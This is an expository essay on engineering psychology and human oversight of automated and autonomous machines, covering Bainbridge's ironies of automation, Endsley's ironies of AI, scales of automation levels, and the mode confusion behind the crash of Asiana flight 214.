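# From automation to autonomy: the engineering psychology of people working with intelligent machines

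## Engineering psychology and what it learned from automation

Engineering psychology is the study of how people perceive, think and act when they work with machines, and the use of that knowledge to design the machines and the work. Its problems range from the order of the knobs on a stove to the layout of an air traffic control centre. Fitts (1947), in *Psychological Research on Equipment Design*, gave an early definition of the field as collecting data on what people can and cannot do and using it to design equipment that suits its operators. Paul Fitts headed the psychology branch at Wright Field, the US Army Air Forces' engineering centre in Ohio. Until then, psychologists there and elsewhere had mostly selected and trained people to fit whatever machines the engineers produced. Fitts thought a minor change to the machine often achieved more than months of training.

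People had studied tools and work before engineering psychology existed. In the early 1900s Frank Gilbreth redesigned the bricklayer's scaffold to hold bricks and mortar at a convenient height. This and a few similar changes raised output from 120 bricks an hour to 350. In the encyclopedia entry *Engineering Psychology*, written in the 1960s, Chapanis counted Gilbreth as a predecessor but thought the two world wars marked a break from such earlier work. Operating a sonar set takes almost no muscle, unlike bricklaying, but it makes severe demands on hearing, attention and judgement, so the rules for saving effort on a building site were of little use.

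The field's best-known story is about Alphonse Chapanis. In 1943 the Army wanted to know why pilots of certain aircraft, including the B-17 bomber, kept retracting the wheels after landing when they meant to retract the flaps. Roscoe (1997), who tells the story largely from memory in *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology*, writes that Chapanis saw at once that the two controls sat side by side and looked the same or nearly the same. The wartime fix was to put a small rubber-tyred wheel on the end of one control and a wedge on the end of the other, and pilots of the modified planes stopped making the mistake. In the Association for Psychological Science's version, B-17s crashed on landing, but the pair of switches is the same. Roscoe also mentions in passing that on the C-47 transport, where the two controls sat apart and worked differently, copilots never retracted the wheels by accident.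 This is the most persuasive evidence that the controls were at fault, because carelessness would have caused the same mistake in both aircraft.

After the war Fitts and his colleague Richard Jones studied such errors systematically. They collected 460 mistakes in operating aircraft controls, according to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022), and another 270 in reading instruments, which they reported in the Aero Medical Laboratory's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947). Misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet made up 13% of the instrument errors. Another 17% were reversals, in which a pilot read a bank or a heading the wrong way round and made matters worse by trying to correct it. Both experienced and new pilots made these mistakes. Fitts and Jones concluded that proper design should eliminate most of them, but that much more research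 was needed to establish what proper design was. Their percentages cover only errors that pilots remembered and were willing to describe anonymously, so they don't measure how often pilots misread an altimeter.

Engineering psychology overlaps with neighbouring fields. Human factors, which Europeans have usually called ergonomics, is broader and includes body measurement and physiology as well as psychology. The definition adopted by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, and reproduced in its *Other Definitions of HF E*, covers all interactions between people and the other elements of a system, and names human well-being as a goal alongside performance. Chapanis thought the distinction between human factors and engineering psychology was more academic than real, and the aviation psychologists Martinussen and Hunter call it irrelevant for practical purposes.

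Human-computer interaction has different origins. Grudin (2005), in *Three Faces of Human–Computer Interaction*, points out that early work on man-machine interfaces dealt with people who could not choose their machines, such as assembly-line workers hired to use a given system and pilots assigned their planes by air forces. Much of human-computer interaction developed around people who can switch from one program to another. NASA nonetheless classifies it as part of human factors.

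### The basic concepts

Engineering psychology relies on a handful of concepts to think about automation, meaning a machine that carries out a defined task by fixed rules with predictable results. The first is situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divides into three levels: perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. A pilot interviewed by Fitts's colleagues described a friend who thought he was flying at 1,500 feet, then looked up and saw trees. His altimeter showed 500 feet, and the ground there was 500 feet high. He failed at the first level, perception, and this also made his understanding and anticipation wrong, because a pilot who reads 500 as 1,500 will reason correctly from the wrong number that he has room to spare and expect that to continue. Another pilot could read the altimeter correctly but fail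 to connect the number with the height of the ground ahead (the second level), or make the connection but misjudge how soon he would reach that ground (the third).

Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person relative to the person's capacity. Another pilot in Fitts's volume described the workload of an instrument landing. Everything is routine until the aircraft passes over the radio beacon. Then, in the few seconds before the field, the pilot has to lower the wheels and flaps, change the propeller pitch and make radio calls while keeping the aircraft on a radio beam, which is the hardest part. Nine times out of ten, he said, the wheels and flaps come down properly but the aircraft ends up off the beam. Too little workload also causes trouble, because it tests vigilance. This is the ability to keep paying attention when hardly anything happens, such as when watching a panel of steady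 gauges on a night shift. Norman Mackworth studied vigilance at Cambridge, where a group of psychologists had started working on equipment problems in 1939.

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a machine, monitors it and intervenes, while a computer operates it from moment to moment. For example, a control-room operator sets a target temperature and leaves the valves to the controller. de Winter and Hancock (2021), in *Why human factors science is demonstrably necessary*, trace the formal idea to remote operations in space in the late 1960s. A signal takes about 20 minutes to reach Mars and return, so controllers on Earth can't steer a rover by hand. They send it targets, and its computer steers. Supervisory control later spread to aircraft, factories and cars, which don't have this delay.

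An operator is out of the loop when they no longer follow the task closely enough to step in effectively. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. In that time they formed predictions and tentative plans for the next few hours. An operator who has spent the shift beside an automatic controller may have no such predictions or plans when the alarm sounds, and will not have half an hour to form them.

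### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London. Her five-page paper deals mostly with process plants. She based her argument on other people's studies and her knowledge of control rooms, not on an experiment of her own. She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one would expect.

The argument begins with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and therefore automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not think how to automate, and little thought may have gone into helping anyone do them. The operator also has to cope with the designer's own errors. So far the argument rests on how the work is divided, not on any human weakness. A designer could instead begin by asking what job would be left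 over and whether a person could do it.

Automation usually leaves the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge, relying on Mackworth's experiments, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, and then somebody has to notice when the alarms have stopped working. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking in what they are.

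Monitoring has a second problem, which would remain even if the operator never tired. The plant uses a computer because it can make decisions faster than a person, based on more variables and more exact criteria, so no person can check those decisions as they happen. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable, using the same judgement that the owners thought inadequate when they bought the computer. Bainbridge called the task impossible. The problem comes from how the work is divided between the operator and the computer, so more training or greater alertness will not solve it.

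Operators who only monitor an automated process lose practice at controlling it. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly from one level to another with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes the output oscillate around the target. Bainbridge argued that after long enough as a monitor, an experienced operator comes to perform like a novice. Knowledge fades too, because quick recall depends on frequent use, and people retain little from classroom teaching without practice. She suspected that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Her argument is plausible, but the studies she cited at this point compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones and did not follow anyone through years of disuse.

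A process that needs manual takeover is probably behaving abnormally and calls for unusual actions. The operator ought to be more skilled and less busy than average, but is likely to be less skilled and busier. An operator who is out of practice cannot easily tell whether a swinging gauge means a fault in the plant or their own clumsy correction. The automatic controller may also have hidden the fault by compensating for it until it no longer could. That last difficulty is again one of design, and Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to monitor the process for unusual movements and to fail obviously. In Fitts lists, which set out what people and machines each do best, one human advantage is that performance declines gradually instead of collapsing. Bainbridge did not want computers to copy this, because a gradual failure can be hard for the person monitoring to spot.

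The distinction between steps that concern people and steps that concern design matters because nobody can re-engineer attention or memory, but a company can change how work is divided, how much people practise and how the machine fails. Most of Bainbridge's remedies are design changes. She recommends that operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, if that is unrealistic, use a simulator. Where a person must follow the computer's decisions, the computer should decide by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient. The plant should shut down automatically if shutting down is simple and cheap. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

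She thought these remedies were incomplete. A simulator cannot rehearse a fault that no one has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies. Written procedures also have gaps, which the operator is there to fill, and she found it odd to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the plant to supply intelligence. In one study she cited, operators performed worse with a computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. In another, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. She took this to mean that computer aids are best used when workload is high.

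### Better machines, rarer failures

Her final irony is the most relevant to later technology. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training, because daily work no longer teaches operators anything about handling problems. If she was right, improving the machine makes the operator's remaining work harder.

The review *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable, but that the ironies remained and new ones had appeared. In cloud computing, for instance, cheap capacity tempts developers to bypass company procedures, which can make the systems they build less dependable. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) define an irony as a solution that makes the problem worse, and apply the idea to their own field's standard remedies of training,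 procedures, design and more automation.

None of this shows that automation has made the world more dangerous. Flying is much safer than it used to be, as de Winter and Hancock acknowledge, although airline pilots may now spend only a few hours a year flying by hand. They also cite a figure of 70% for the share of aviation accidents caused primarily by human error. That share can stay high, or even rise, while the number of accidents falls, because engineers have removed other causes. Bainbridge's claim was about what happens on the rare occasions when the person is needed.

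An autonomous machine can choose its own actions towards a goal in conditions its designers did not fully specify. It might therefore handle the abnormal conditions that Bainbridge's designer had to leave to the operator. Xu and Ge (2020), in *Engineering psychology in the era of artificial intelligence*, expect people and machines to become teammates, which would fit Bainbridge's wish for people and computers to work on decisions together. But the operator of a conventional plant could at least learn what correct behaviour looked like, such as the curve a temperature should follow through a batch, and a machine that chooses its own route to a goal provides no such curve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies Bainbridge's reasoning to AI agents, software that carries out a task of many steps by choosing and using tools, and concludes that the more capable the system, the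 harder it is for a person to intervene reliably. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adds that a user can keep prompting, reviewing and approving an agent's work while attending to it only superficially, and that researchers know less about how the quality of oversight changes as such an interaction goes on.

Elevators and dishwashers, which De Winter and Hancock mention among the few fully automatic systems in common use, have no supervisor whose manual skills could decline. Their tasks are narrow enough for designers to automate completely. Most autonomous machines work in much less orderly surroundings, and a person is still answerable for them. Better technology may bring these machines closer to full automation, or it may only make human intervention rarer and leave the person less ready to intervene.

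## What changes when a machine is autonomous

Bainbridge wrote about automatic controllers, and whether her argument also applies to autonomous machines depends on how the two differ. Some human factors researchers think a machine that can learn and choose its own actions is a new kind of machine and needs new theory. Others see it as further automation, with the same problems made worse.

*Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems* (Xu, Dainoff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes sharply between automation and autonomy. Its example of automation is the airliner autopilot. Pilots have to take over from it when something happens that its designers did not plan for. The paper describes an autonomous system as having some human-like ability to sense, learn, reason and adapt, so it can cope with some situations that nobody fully anticipated, but its results are not fully predictable.

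They compare the two in a table of six rows. Automated systems, such as washing machines, elevators and production lines, have limited sensing, cannot learn or reason, need a person to start them, and cannot adapt to unpredictable surroundings. Their results are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Autonomous systems, such as smart speakers, self-driving vehicles and intelligent robots, can to varying degrees sense, learn, reason, adapt and start on their own, and their results may be unexpected. According to the last row, both kinds of system need human intervention, and a person must be the ultimate decision maker.

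Xu and colleagues conclude that autonomy is not simply a higher level of automation. An elevator that runs all day without an attendant is highly automated but has almost none of the abilities in their table, whereas a smart speaker has several of them, even though it does very little and sometimes plays the wrong song. The distinction is useful, but the table has weak points. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some entries describe AI that may not have existed when they wrote. The last row is a requirement rather than an observation, since nobody supervises a washing machine through its cycle.

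Determinism is also a weaker guide to the operator's experience than the table implies. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, investigators attributed both crashes to a new system that automatically pushed the nose down to prevent a stall. The pilots had not been adequately trained to switch it off when it activated in error. The system followed fixed rules and did not learn, yet its behaviour surprised the pilots.

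David Kaber, an industrial engineer, sets stricter conditions for autonomy in a framework he published in 2018 and returned to in a later talk. In *Unmanned Systems Research and a Framework of Autonomous and Automated Agents*, Kaber (2026) requires an autonomous agent to be viable in its setting, to perform its defined tasks independently and to govern itself when forming goals. He thinks an autonomous agent, unlike an automated one, should not make demands on the people and surroundings it works with. For example, a factory robot arm that needs parts delivered at the same angle every time, a safety fence and somebody to clear jams would not meet his conditions, however long it ran unattended.

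Few current machines would meet Kaber's conditions for autonomy. A robotaxi can find its way through the streets it serves, but the passenger chooses the destination, and the company's staff charge it, clean it and sometimes advise it. A coding agent, which reads, edits and tests software, may plan all its own steps, but a user gives it the goal. The conditions are therefore more useful for identifying what people still have to supply than for sorting machines into autonomous and non-autonomous ones.

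### Endsley's ironies

Mica Endsley, who devised the three levels of situation awareness, puts much less weight on the distinction. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) describes AI as an advanced form of automation, aimed at perceptual and cognitive tasks. She argues that someone who has to watch a machine and correct it faces the difficulties Bainbridge described, whether an engineer wrote the machine's rules or a learning algorithm derived its behaviour from data. The same reasoning underlies her automation conundrum, that more reliable automation leaves its operators less ready to take over.

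Endsley adds five ironies to Bainbridge's, all of which come from AI itself. One is that AI is not very intelligent. In early 2023, she thought that ChatGPT mimicked intelligence by rephrasing information, and that machine learning handled new situations badly because it lacked a model of cause and effect. This irony is now dated, because AI systems reason far better and solve many problems unlike any in their training. The other four describe difficulties that grow as AI improves, so progress since 2023 makes them more relevant.

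The more intelligent and adaptive the AI, the harder it is to understand. People predict a machine's behaviour from a mental model, a working picture of what it does and why. A system built by machine learning has no distinct rules for users to learn, and even its developers may not know which features of a situation it relies on. Users have to build a model from experience, and they often get it wrong. The system may then change, leaving even a good model out of date.

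The severity of that last difficulty depends on when the machine learns. Xu and colleagues mention recommendation software that adjusts continuously to what its users do, and vehicles whose behaviour changes with software and hardware upgrades. The company can warn and retrain operators when it releases an upgrade, but if a system learns continuously, there is no obvious time to schedule retraining.

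Capable AI also weakens people's ability to make up for its shortcomings. People who realise they have lost track of what is happening usually act cautiously and look for more information, but people are poor judges of their own situation awareness. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found very little correlation between people's actual situation awareness and their own rating of it. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported more complacency. Both could be true, since a driver freed from steering can look around more but may at other times pay less attention to the road.

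Another irony concerns bias. Endsley's definition includes any use of an AI system outside its training conditions. A person is supposed to catch the resulting errors, but may not know what those conditions were. The person's check is also not independent, because people tend to start from the AI's recommendation and look for evidence that supports it. A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first may therefore add less protection than the organisation expects.

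Endsley's final irony is that natural language makes AI harder to judge. People decide how far to trust information by its source, its age and whether other evidence conflicts with it, and a fluent answer can hide all of these. In an early 2023 test with 100 questions on known misinformation topics, ChatGPT produced false narratives for 80% of them. Endsley expected the filtering of misinformation to improve but thought the missing cues would remain a problem, so her argument doesn't depend on that old error rate.

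All four ironies matter only as long as somebody has to catch the machine's mistakes. If an AI system did a whole task as reliably as an elevator does, it would matter little to the user that the system was hard to understand. The difficult case is a system that works well enough that people stop checking it but still makes mistakes they need to catch.

The disagreement extends to vocabulary. Endsley advises against the words "intelligent" and "autonomous" because they encourage unrealistic expectations, and she cites several studies of misleading names for AI systems. Xu, Gao and Ge (2024), in *New research paradigms and agenda of human factors science*, worry instead that people who confuse autonomy with automation will underestimate the harm autonomy can do. Endsley has the better evidence on names, but her own list of ironies supports the distinction Xu's group draws between autonomy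 and automation, since opacity and continual change give an operator problems that a fixed rule does not.

### Three scales

Long before this dispute, engineers had tried to rank machines by how much they leave to people. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying the remote control of undersea robots, described ten levels of automation. In the version now commonly used, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto it. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without consulting the person. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

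A single number cannot show which part of the work the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens) therefore divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic. In air traffic control, for instance, a computer might collect radar positions and predict a conflict between two aircraft, while the controller chooses a new heading and gives the instruction.

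The engineering standards body SAE International has a scale of driving automation for road vehicles, from 0 to 5. At level 0 the driver does all the driving. A level 1 system handles either steering or speed, and a level 2 system handles both while the driver supervises. At level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must take over on request. A level 4 system doesn't need the driver to take over within its set conditions, because it can bring the vehicle to a safe stop itself. A level 5 system has no restriction on conditions.

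Applying the three scales to an autopilot, a robotaxi and a coding agent gives roughly these results:

| Machine | Sheridan and Verplank's levels | Four stages | SAE level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot holding an altitude | 1 for choosing the altitude, about 7 for moving the controls | High for measuring, analysing and implementing; low for selecting the flight path | None; nearest to 2 by analogy |
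| Robotaxi in its service area | 1 for choosing the destination, 7 or higher for manoeuvres | High at all four | 4 |
| Coding agent | 5 if it asks before each command, 7 or higher if it does not | High at all four, unless a person must approve the changes | None |

The autopilot is at level 1 and level 7 at the same time, so an average of 4 would not describe either of the pilot's jobs. The coding agent's level depends on a setting that its user can change in seconds. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* similarly argues that a capable agent still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Conversely, an incompetent agent with no approval step would rank near the top.

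The four stages suit work that moves from information to action, but a coding agent often acts first. It changes a line and runs the program to find out what is wrong, so a single command is both an action and a way of acquiring information. The SAE scale puts a robotaxi at level 4 whether a remote worker advises it every few minutes or once a month, although these are very different jobs for the worker.

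None of the scales accounts for learning or the choice of goals. An autopilot and a robotaxi can both score about 7 for moving the controls, although only the robotaxi has to predict what a cyclist will do. According to Xu and colleagues, Kaber argues that the older classifications never covered agents that form objectives and determine their own courses of action.

### The case against levels

Some critics think better scales would not help. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) argued that autonomy is not a single quantity. They separated self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to look after itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A company could make a coding agent more self-directed by letting it release software without approval, but if the agent could not tell whether the software worked, more failures would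 go unnoticed. Conversely, a capable agent that has to ask permission for every trivial edit wastes its user's time.

Levels of autonomy are another of the seven myths. According to the University of Colorado's summary, the rest include the beliefs that autonomy is a "widget", that full autonomy removes the need for human collaboration, and that autonomy is always desirable. The widget myth can mislead buyers into treating autonomy as a component to install, when it also changes the work of everyone around the machine.

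Bradshaw's group was responding to *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US Department of Defense. The Board wanted the department to abandon levels of autonomy because they draw attention to the computer and away from its work with the operator. It proposed that designers instead consider three things, which ClearanceJobs' *Unmanned systems missions uncoordinated hindered by design* (2012) lists: cognitive echelon (whose decisions the machine affects, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander), mission timelines (how the division of work changes during a mission) and human-machine trade spaces (what each division gains and loses).

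The Board did not sharply distinguish automation from autonomy either. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) quotes the Board's definition, which covers any capability that makes an action automatic or, within set boundaries, "self-governing". An ordinary autopilot would therefore qualify. Such a broad definition may be convenient for a procurement department, but it hides the differences that Xu and Kaber want designers to notice.

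The strongest evidence against levels of automation casts doubt on whether they let a designer predict how people will perform, as a useful scale should. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning examined a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that had found performance to vary predictably with automation. They pointed out that only four of the experiments used participants who were not students. In those four, most of the correlations between the degree of automation (how much of a task, and how late a stage of it, the machine performs) and the results were zero. Routine performance fell with more automation in a study of military personnel but rose in a study of airline pilots. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own simulator experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators, situation awareness improved as more of the procedures were automated.

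Five experiments cannot settle the matter. Only one of them, with air traffic controllers, measured what happened when people went back to manual work, the situation that worried Bainbridge, and it found no effect. The evidence is a good reason to distrust predictions about professionals in a control room that are based on students in a laboratory, but it only weakly supports the view that automation leaves professionals unharmed.

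Practical experience also counts against rigid levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 2013 report on flight path management, which found that several airlines began with a fixed hierarchy and later dropped it. Pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, so the combinations do not form a hierarchy. At a petroleum engineers' workshop in 2014, a speaker asked whether anybody found levels useful for automating drilling, and nobody did.

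Kaber has defended levels against such criticism. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he admits that the predictions are imprecise but finds levels handy and does not want to discard them before there is a replacement. In his slides, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, Kaber (2019) proposes making levels more detailed by describing how people respond at each one. He gives the SAE scale as an example of one that needs further specification. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that after 65 years the concept itself is probably at fault, and that lacking an alternative is no reason to keep a theory that predicts badly.

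The critics are right about prediction, but levels are also useful for specifying what a person must do. At SAE level 2, the driver must watch the road continuously. At level 3, the driver can stop watching but must be ready to take over, and at level 4 nobody has to be ready. Drivers, insurers and courts need to know which of these requirements applies. The scale is incomplete even for this purpose, because it excludes emergency braking, which Jamieson and Skraaning note can also take control of the car. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes a similar use for software, in which an outside body would certify how autonomously an agent behaves.

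### How much autonomy to build

Peter Hancock has argued that society should decide on limits for autonomous systems before a dangerous pattern becomes obvious, because by then it may be too late to impose them. A system that learns becomes less predictable over time, while the people responsible for it become more remote from what it does. Xu and colleagues report that in 2019 he compared the boom in autonomous technology to a horse that has already left the stables.

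Hancock's argument is most persuasive for systems that keep learning in use and are hard to recall. It is weaker where a company tests each version and can withdraw it, because each release is a chance to apply a limit. Limits can also do harm. If a driverless vehicle were safer than the drivers it replaced, keeping it off the road would cause deaths as well as prevent them. His argument therefore supports limits on particular uses, based on evidence about each, better than it supports a general limit.

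The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, so a design can be high on both. He rejects the assumption behind the debate that more automation must mean less human control. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, by contrast, each step up takes some control away from the person. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer decides what to photograph and when, can change the settings, and can delete the result. Shneiderman also warns against too much human control and too much automation, since some tasks need a machine to act faster than a person could and others need a person's skill.

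The camera is an easy case, because a bad photograph is visible at once and does no harm. A robotaxi passenger can choose the destination and ask the car to stop, but cannot usefully correct its steering in the half-second before a collision. Coding agents fall in between, because a user can inspect and undo an edit to a file but cannot recall an email the agent has sent to customers. High automation and high control are compatible when the person has time to see what is happening and can reverse it. Without those conditions, a stop button may give the person little real control, and Endsley's ironies suggest that the person may not notice when to press it.

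Xu and his colleagues want a person to keep final control of vehicles even at SAE levels 4 and 5, remotely if necessary. *Human-AI interaction* (Xu, Ge and Gao, 2021) gives the example of Udelv's delivery vehicle, which drives itself at level 4 in certain public areas while a person can step in through a remote monitoring system. Remote control is sensible where the vehicle can stop and wait for help, but it cannot protect people in an emergency that is over before the remote worker has understood the scene.

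Research does not show that more machine autonomy generally improves or worsens performance. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on people working with AI, found that performance depends on how the person and the AI share control, how smoothly responsibility passes between them, and whether the person stays aware of the work and still feels that it is theirs. Researchers separately disagree about whether an autonomous machine should be called a teammate.

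For design, it is more useful to ask which properties a machine has than whether it is autonomous. The properties do not always occur together. Software that flags possible tumours on a scan may have learned to do so in a way nobody can explain, yet take no action of its own. A chess program with hand-written rules chooses its own moves without learning anything. The table shows what each property changes for the operator.

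| Property | Operator of a machine without it | Operator of a machine with it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Can rely on training and experience until engineers change the rules | Needs to know when the machine's behaviour has changed, and may need retraining although the task is the same |
| Unpredictability | Can expect the same result from the same conditions, and can reproduce a fault | Cannot assume that one success guarantees the next, and has to judge the machine on many results |
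| Self-chosen action | Can compare the machine's actions with a known correct course | Has to judge an unfamiliar course while it unfolds, or set limits on it beforehand |
| Opacity | Can ask an engineer which rule produced an action, even if the display does not show it | May find that nobody knows the reason, and has to check the result by other means |

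## How operators lose track of what the machine is doing

Operators have to notice that something is wrong before they can correct a machine. Bainbridge explained why people who only watch a process are slow to notice problems. Later researchers described how awareness fades step by step and tested parts of that account in experiments.

A refinery operator who controls the temperature of a distillation column by hand, using a steam valve, has to keep checking the temperature to decide on each adjustment and see whether it worked. Once an automatic controller takes over, the operator has no immediate use for the reading. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) distinguish three roles that leave people in this position. A supervisor watches a computer's actions and steps in if they look wrong. A monitor waits for a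 critical event, such as a gauge moving too far. A passive information processor follows somebody else's decisions and accepts or rejects them. The roles overlap, and in all of them the operator mostly takes in information without acting on it.

The operator then looks less often, especially at things that seem unlikely to change. Suppose the operator checked the temperature every ten seconds when controlling it by hand, and now checks every two minutes. A fault that starts at a random moment now goes unseen for an average of one minute instead of five seconds. Alarms shorten the delay, but only for faults that the designers thought of.

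Between checks, the operator relies on a mental picture of the process, and that picture goes out of date. For example, the controller may have opened the steam valve fully to make up for a blocked pipe, while the operator still thinks the valve is half open. When the temperature finally drops, the operator acts on the old picture and raises the temperature setting, which does nothing because the valve cannot open any further. An alarm would alert the operator sooner, but the operator would still have to work out what had happened since the last check.

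Kaber and Endsley give a real example of such a hidden fault. A Boeing 747 was gradually losing power in one engine over the Pacific, and the autopilot compensated so well that the crew did not notice. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the pilots regained control.

### Two early experiments

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested whether passivity itself makes operators lose track. Their participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. The system's share of the work ranged from none to the whole decision. When it failed, the participants had to decide alone. Those who had worked with more automation generally took longer to decide and had poorer situation awareness. They could still report the facts in front of them, but they understood less of what the facts meant.

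Distraction and overload are poor explanations, because the participants had no second task and their workload did not differ reliably between levels of automation. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. Their result suggests that making operators look at the display more often would solve only part of the problem, since these participants had seen the information.

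Kaber and Endsley compared ten levels of automation, which divided four functions between a person and a computer: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Thirty students watched boxes of different colours and sizes move towards the centre of a screen, and earned points by eliminating them before they arrived. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them the automation cut out three times, for a minute each time. In the other two the experimenters froze the screen three times and asked the students what was happening in the task.

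The students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped carry it out, and with fewer when the computer also helped devise it. They let the most boxes reach the centre when they worked entirely by hand. Automating the action helped more than automating the choice of strategy, at least in a fast game played by students.

### Mode confusion and Asiana flight 214

In both experiments the automation stopped. Outside the laboratory it often keeps working, but does something other than what the operator thinks it is doing. Much automation has several modes, and the same input has different effects in different modes. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, defines a mode error as an action that would be right in one mode but is carried out when the machine is in another. Such an error requires both a person who has lost track of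 the mode and a machine whose response depends on it.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied the problem among airline pilots. Their report *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993) includes a paper titled "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?" Pilots ask this after an automation surprise, when they discover that the machine has done something they did not expect or has failed to do something they expected. In the same report, Woods observes that badly adapted technology tends to add new demands when people are already busiest.

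Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, went wrong in this way on its approach to San Francisco on 6 July 2013. It hit the seawall in front of the runway in clear weather, and three of the 307 people on board died. The pilot flying was an experienced Airbus captain with 33 hours on the 777, according to AIN's *Asiana 214*, an aviation news report. The captain beside him had 3,200 hours on the 777 and was on his first flight as an instructor. A third pilot was observing.

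The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the approach in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). Five nautical miles from the runway, the plane was well above its proper path. To descend faster, the pilot chose an autopilot mode called flight level change, which takes the plane to the altitude the crew has selected. Less than a minute earlier, he had selected 3,000 feet in case the crew had to abandon the landing. The plane was already below that, so it began to climb. He switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

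That last action changed the mode of the autothrottle, which normally adjusts the engines to maintain a chosen speed. In the new mode, HOLD, it leaves the levers wherever the pilot puts them. The word HOLD appeared in green in front of each pilot, but none of the three noticed. At 500 feet the plane was flying at exactly the right speed, 137 knots, and was only slightly above its path, so a pilot who checked only speed and path would have been reassured. But the engines were idling, and the plane was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of about 700.

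The speed then fell to about 110 knots. Rosenkrans (2015), in *Lasting Impact*, reports a talk by two of the investigators, who said the instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed and the pilot flying took at least 24. One of the investigators, Roger Cox, writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that the instructor pushed the levers forward 28 seconds after the speed dropped below 137 knots. By then the plane was below 100 feet and too slow to climb away.

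*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper, traces mode confusion to difficulty identifying the current mode, understanding how the machine behaves in it, and predicting what it will do. The crew of Flight 214 had all three problems. They missed the autothrottle's change to HOLD mode. The pilot flying believed that the autothrottle would go back to controlling speed after he had moved the levers. He also expected a protective feature to engage the autothrottle if the plane became too slow. This feature normally works at 8 knots below the landing reference speed, but it does not work in HOLD.

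The pilots paid less attention to the airspeed because they thought the autothrottle was controlling it and they were busy with the flaps, the checklist and the landing clearance. The pilot flying might still have felt the speed falling, because a slowing aircraft needs a stronger pull on the control column. But he had not trimmed the plane to relieve the load and was already pulling with 15 to 20 pounds of force, so a few more pounds were hard to notice.

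The crew came close to correcting the error by accident. Some Asiana pilots had an informal habit of turning off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, and then turning one back on. When the autopilot is off, having both flight directors off at the same time resets the autothrottle to controlling speed. Boeing's manuals for the 777 did not mention this effect, according to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides from the investigation. On flight 214 the two were never off at the same time, so the reset did not happen.

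The NTSB named the crew's handling and monitoring of the approach as the probable cause. It listed the complexity of the automatic systems, which Boeing and Asiana had described inadequately, as a contributing factor. Asiana wanted the design to take more of the blame, arguing that the autothrottle should have kept the plane fast enough after the pilot put it into HOLD, according to WGBH's news report *NTSB* (2014). Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, said that designers trying to compensate for unreliable people had "unwittingly created opportunities for new error types".

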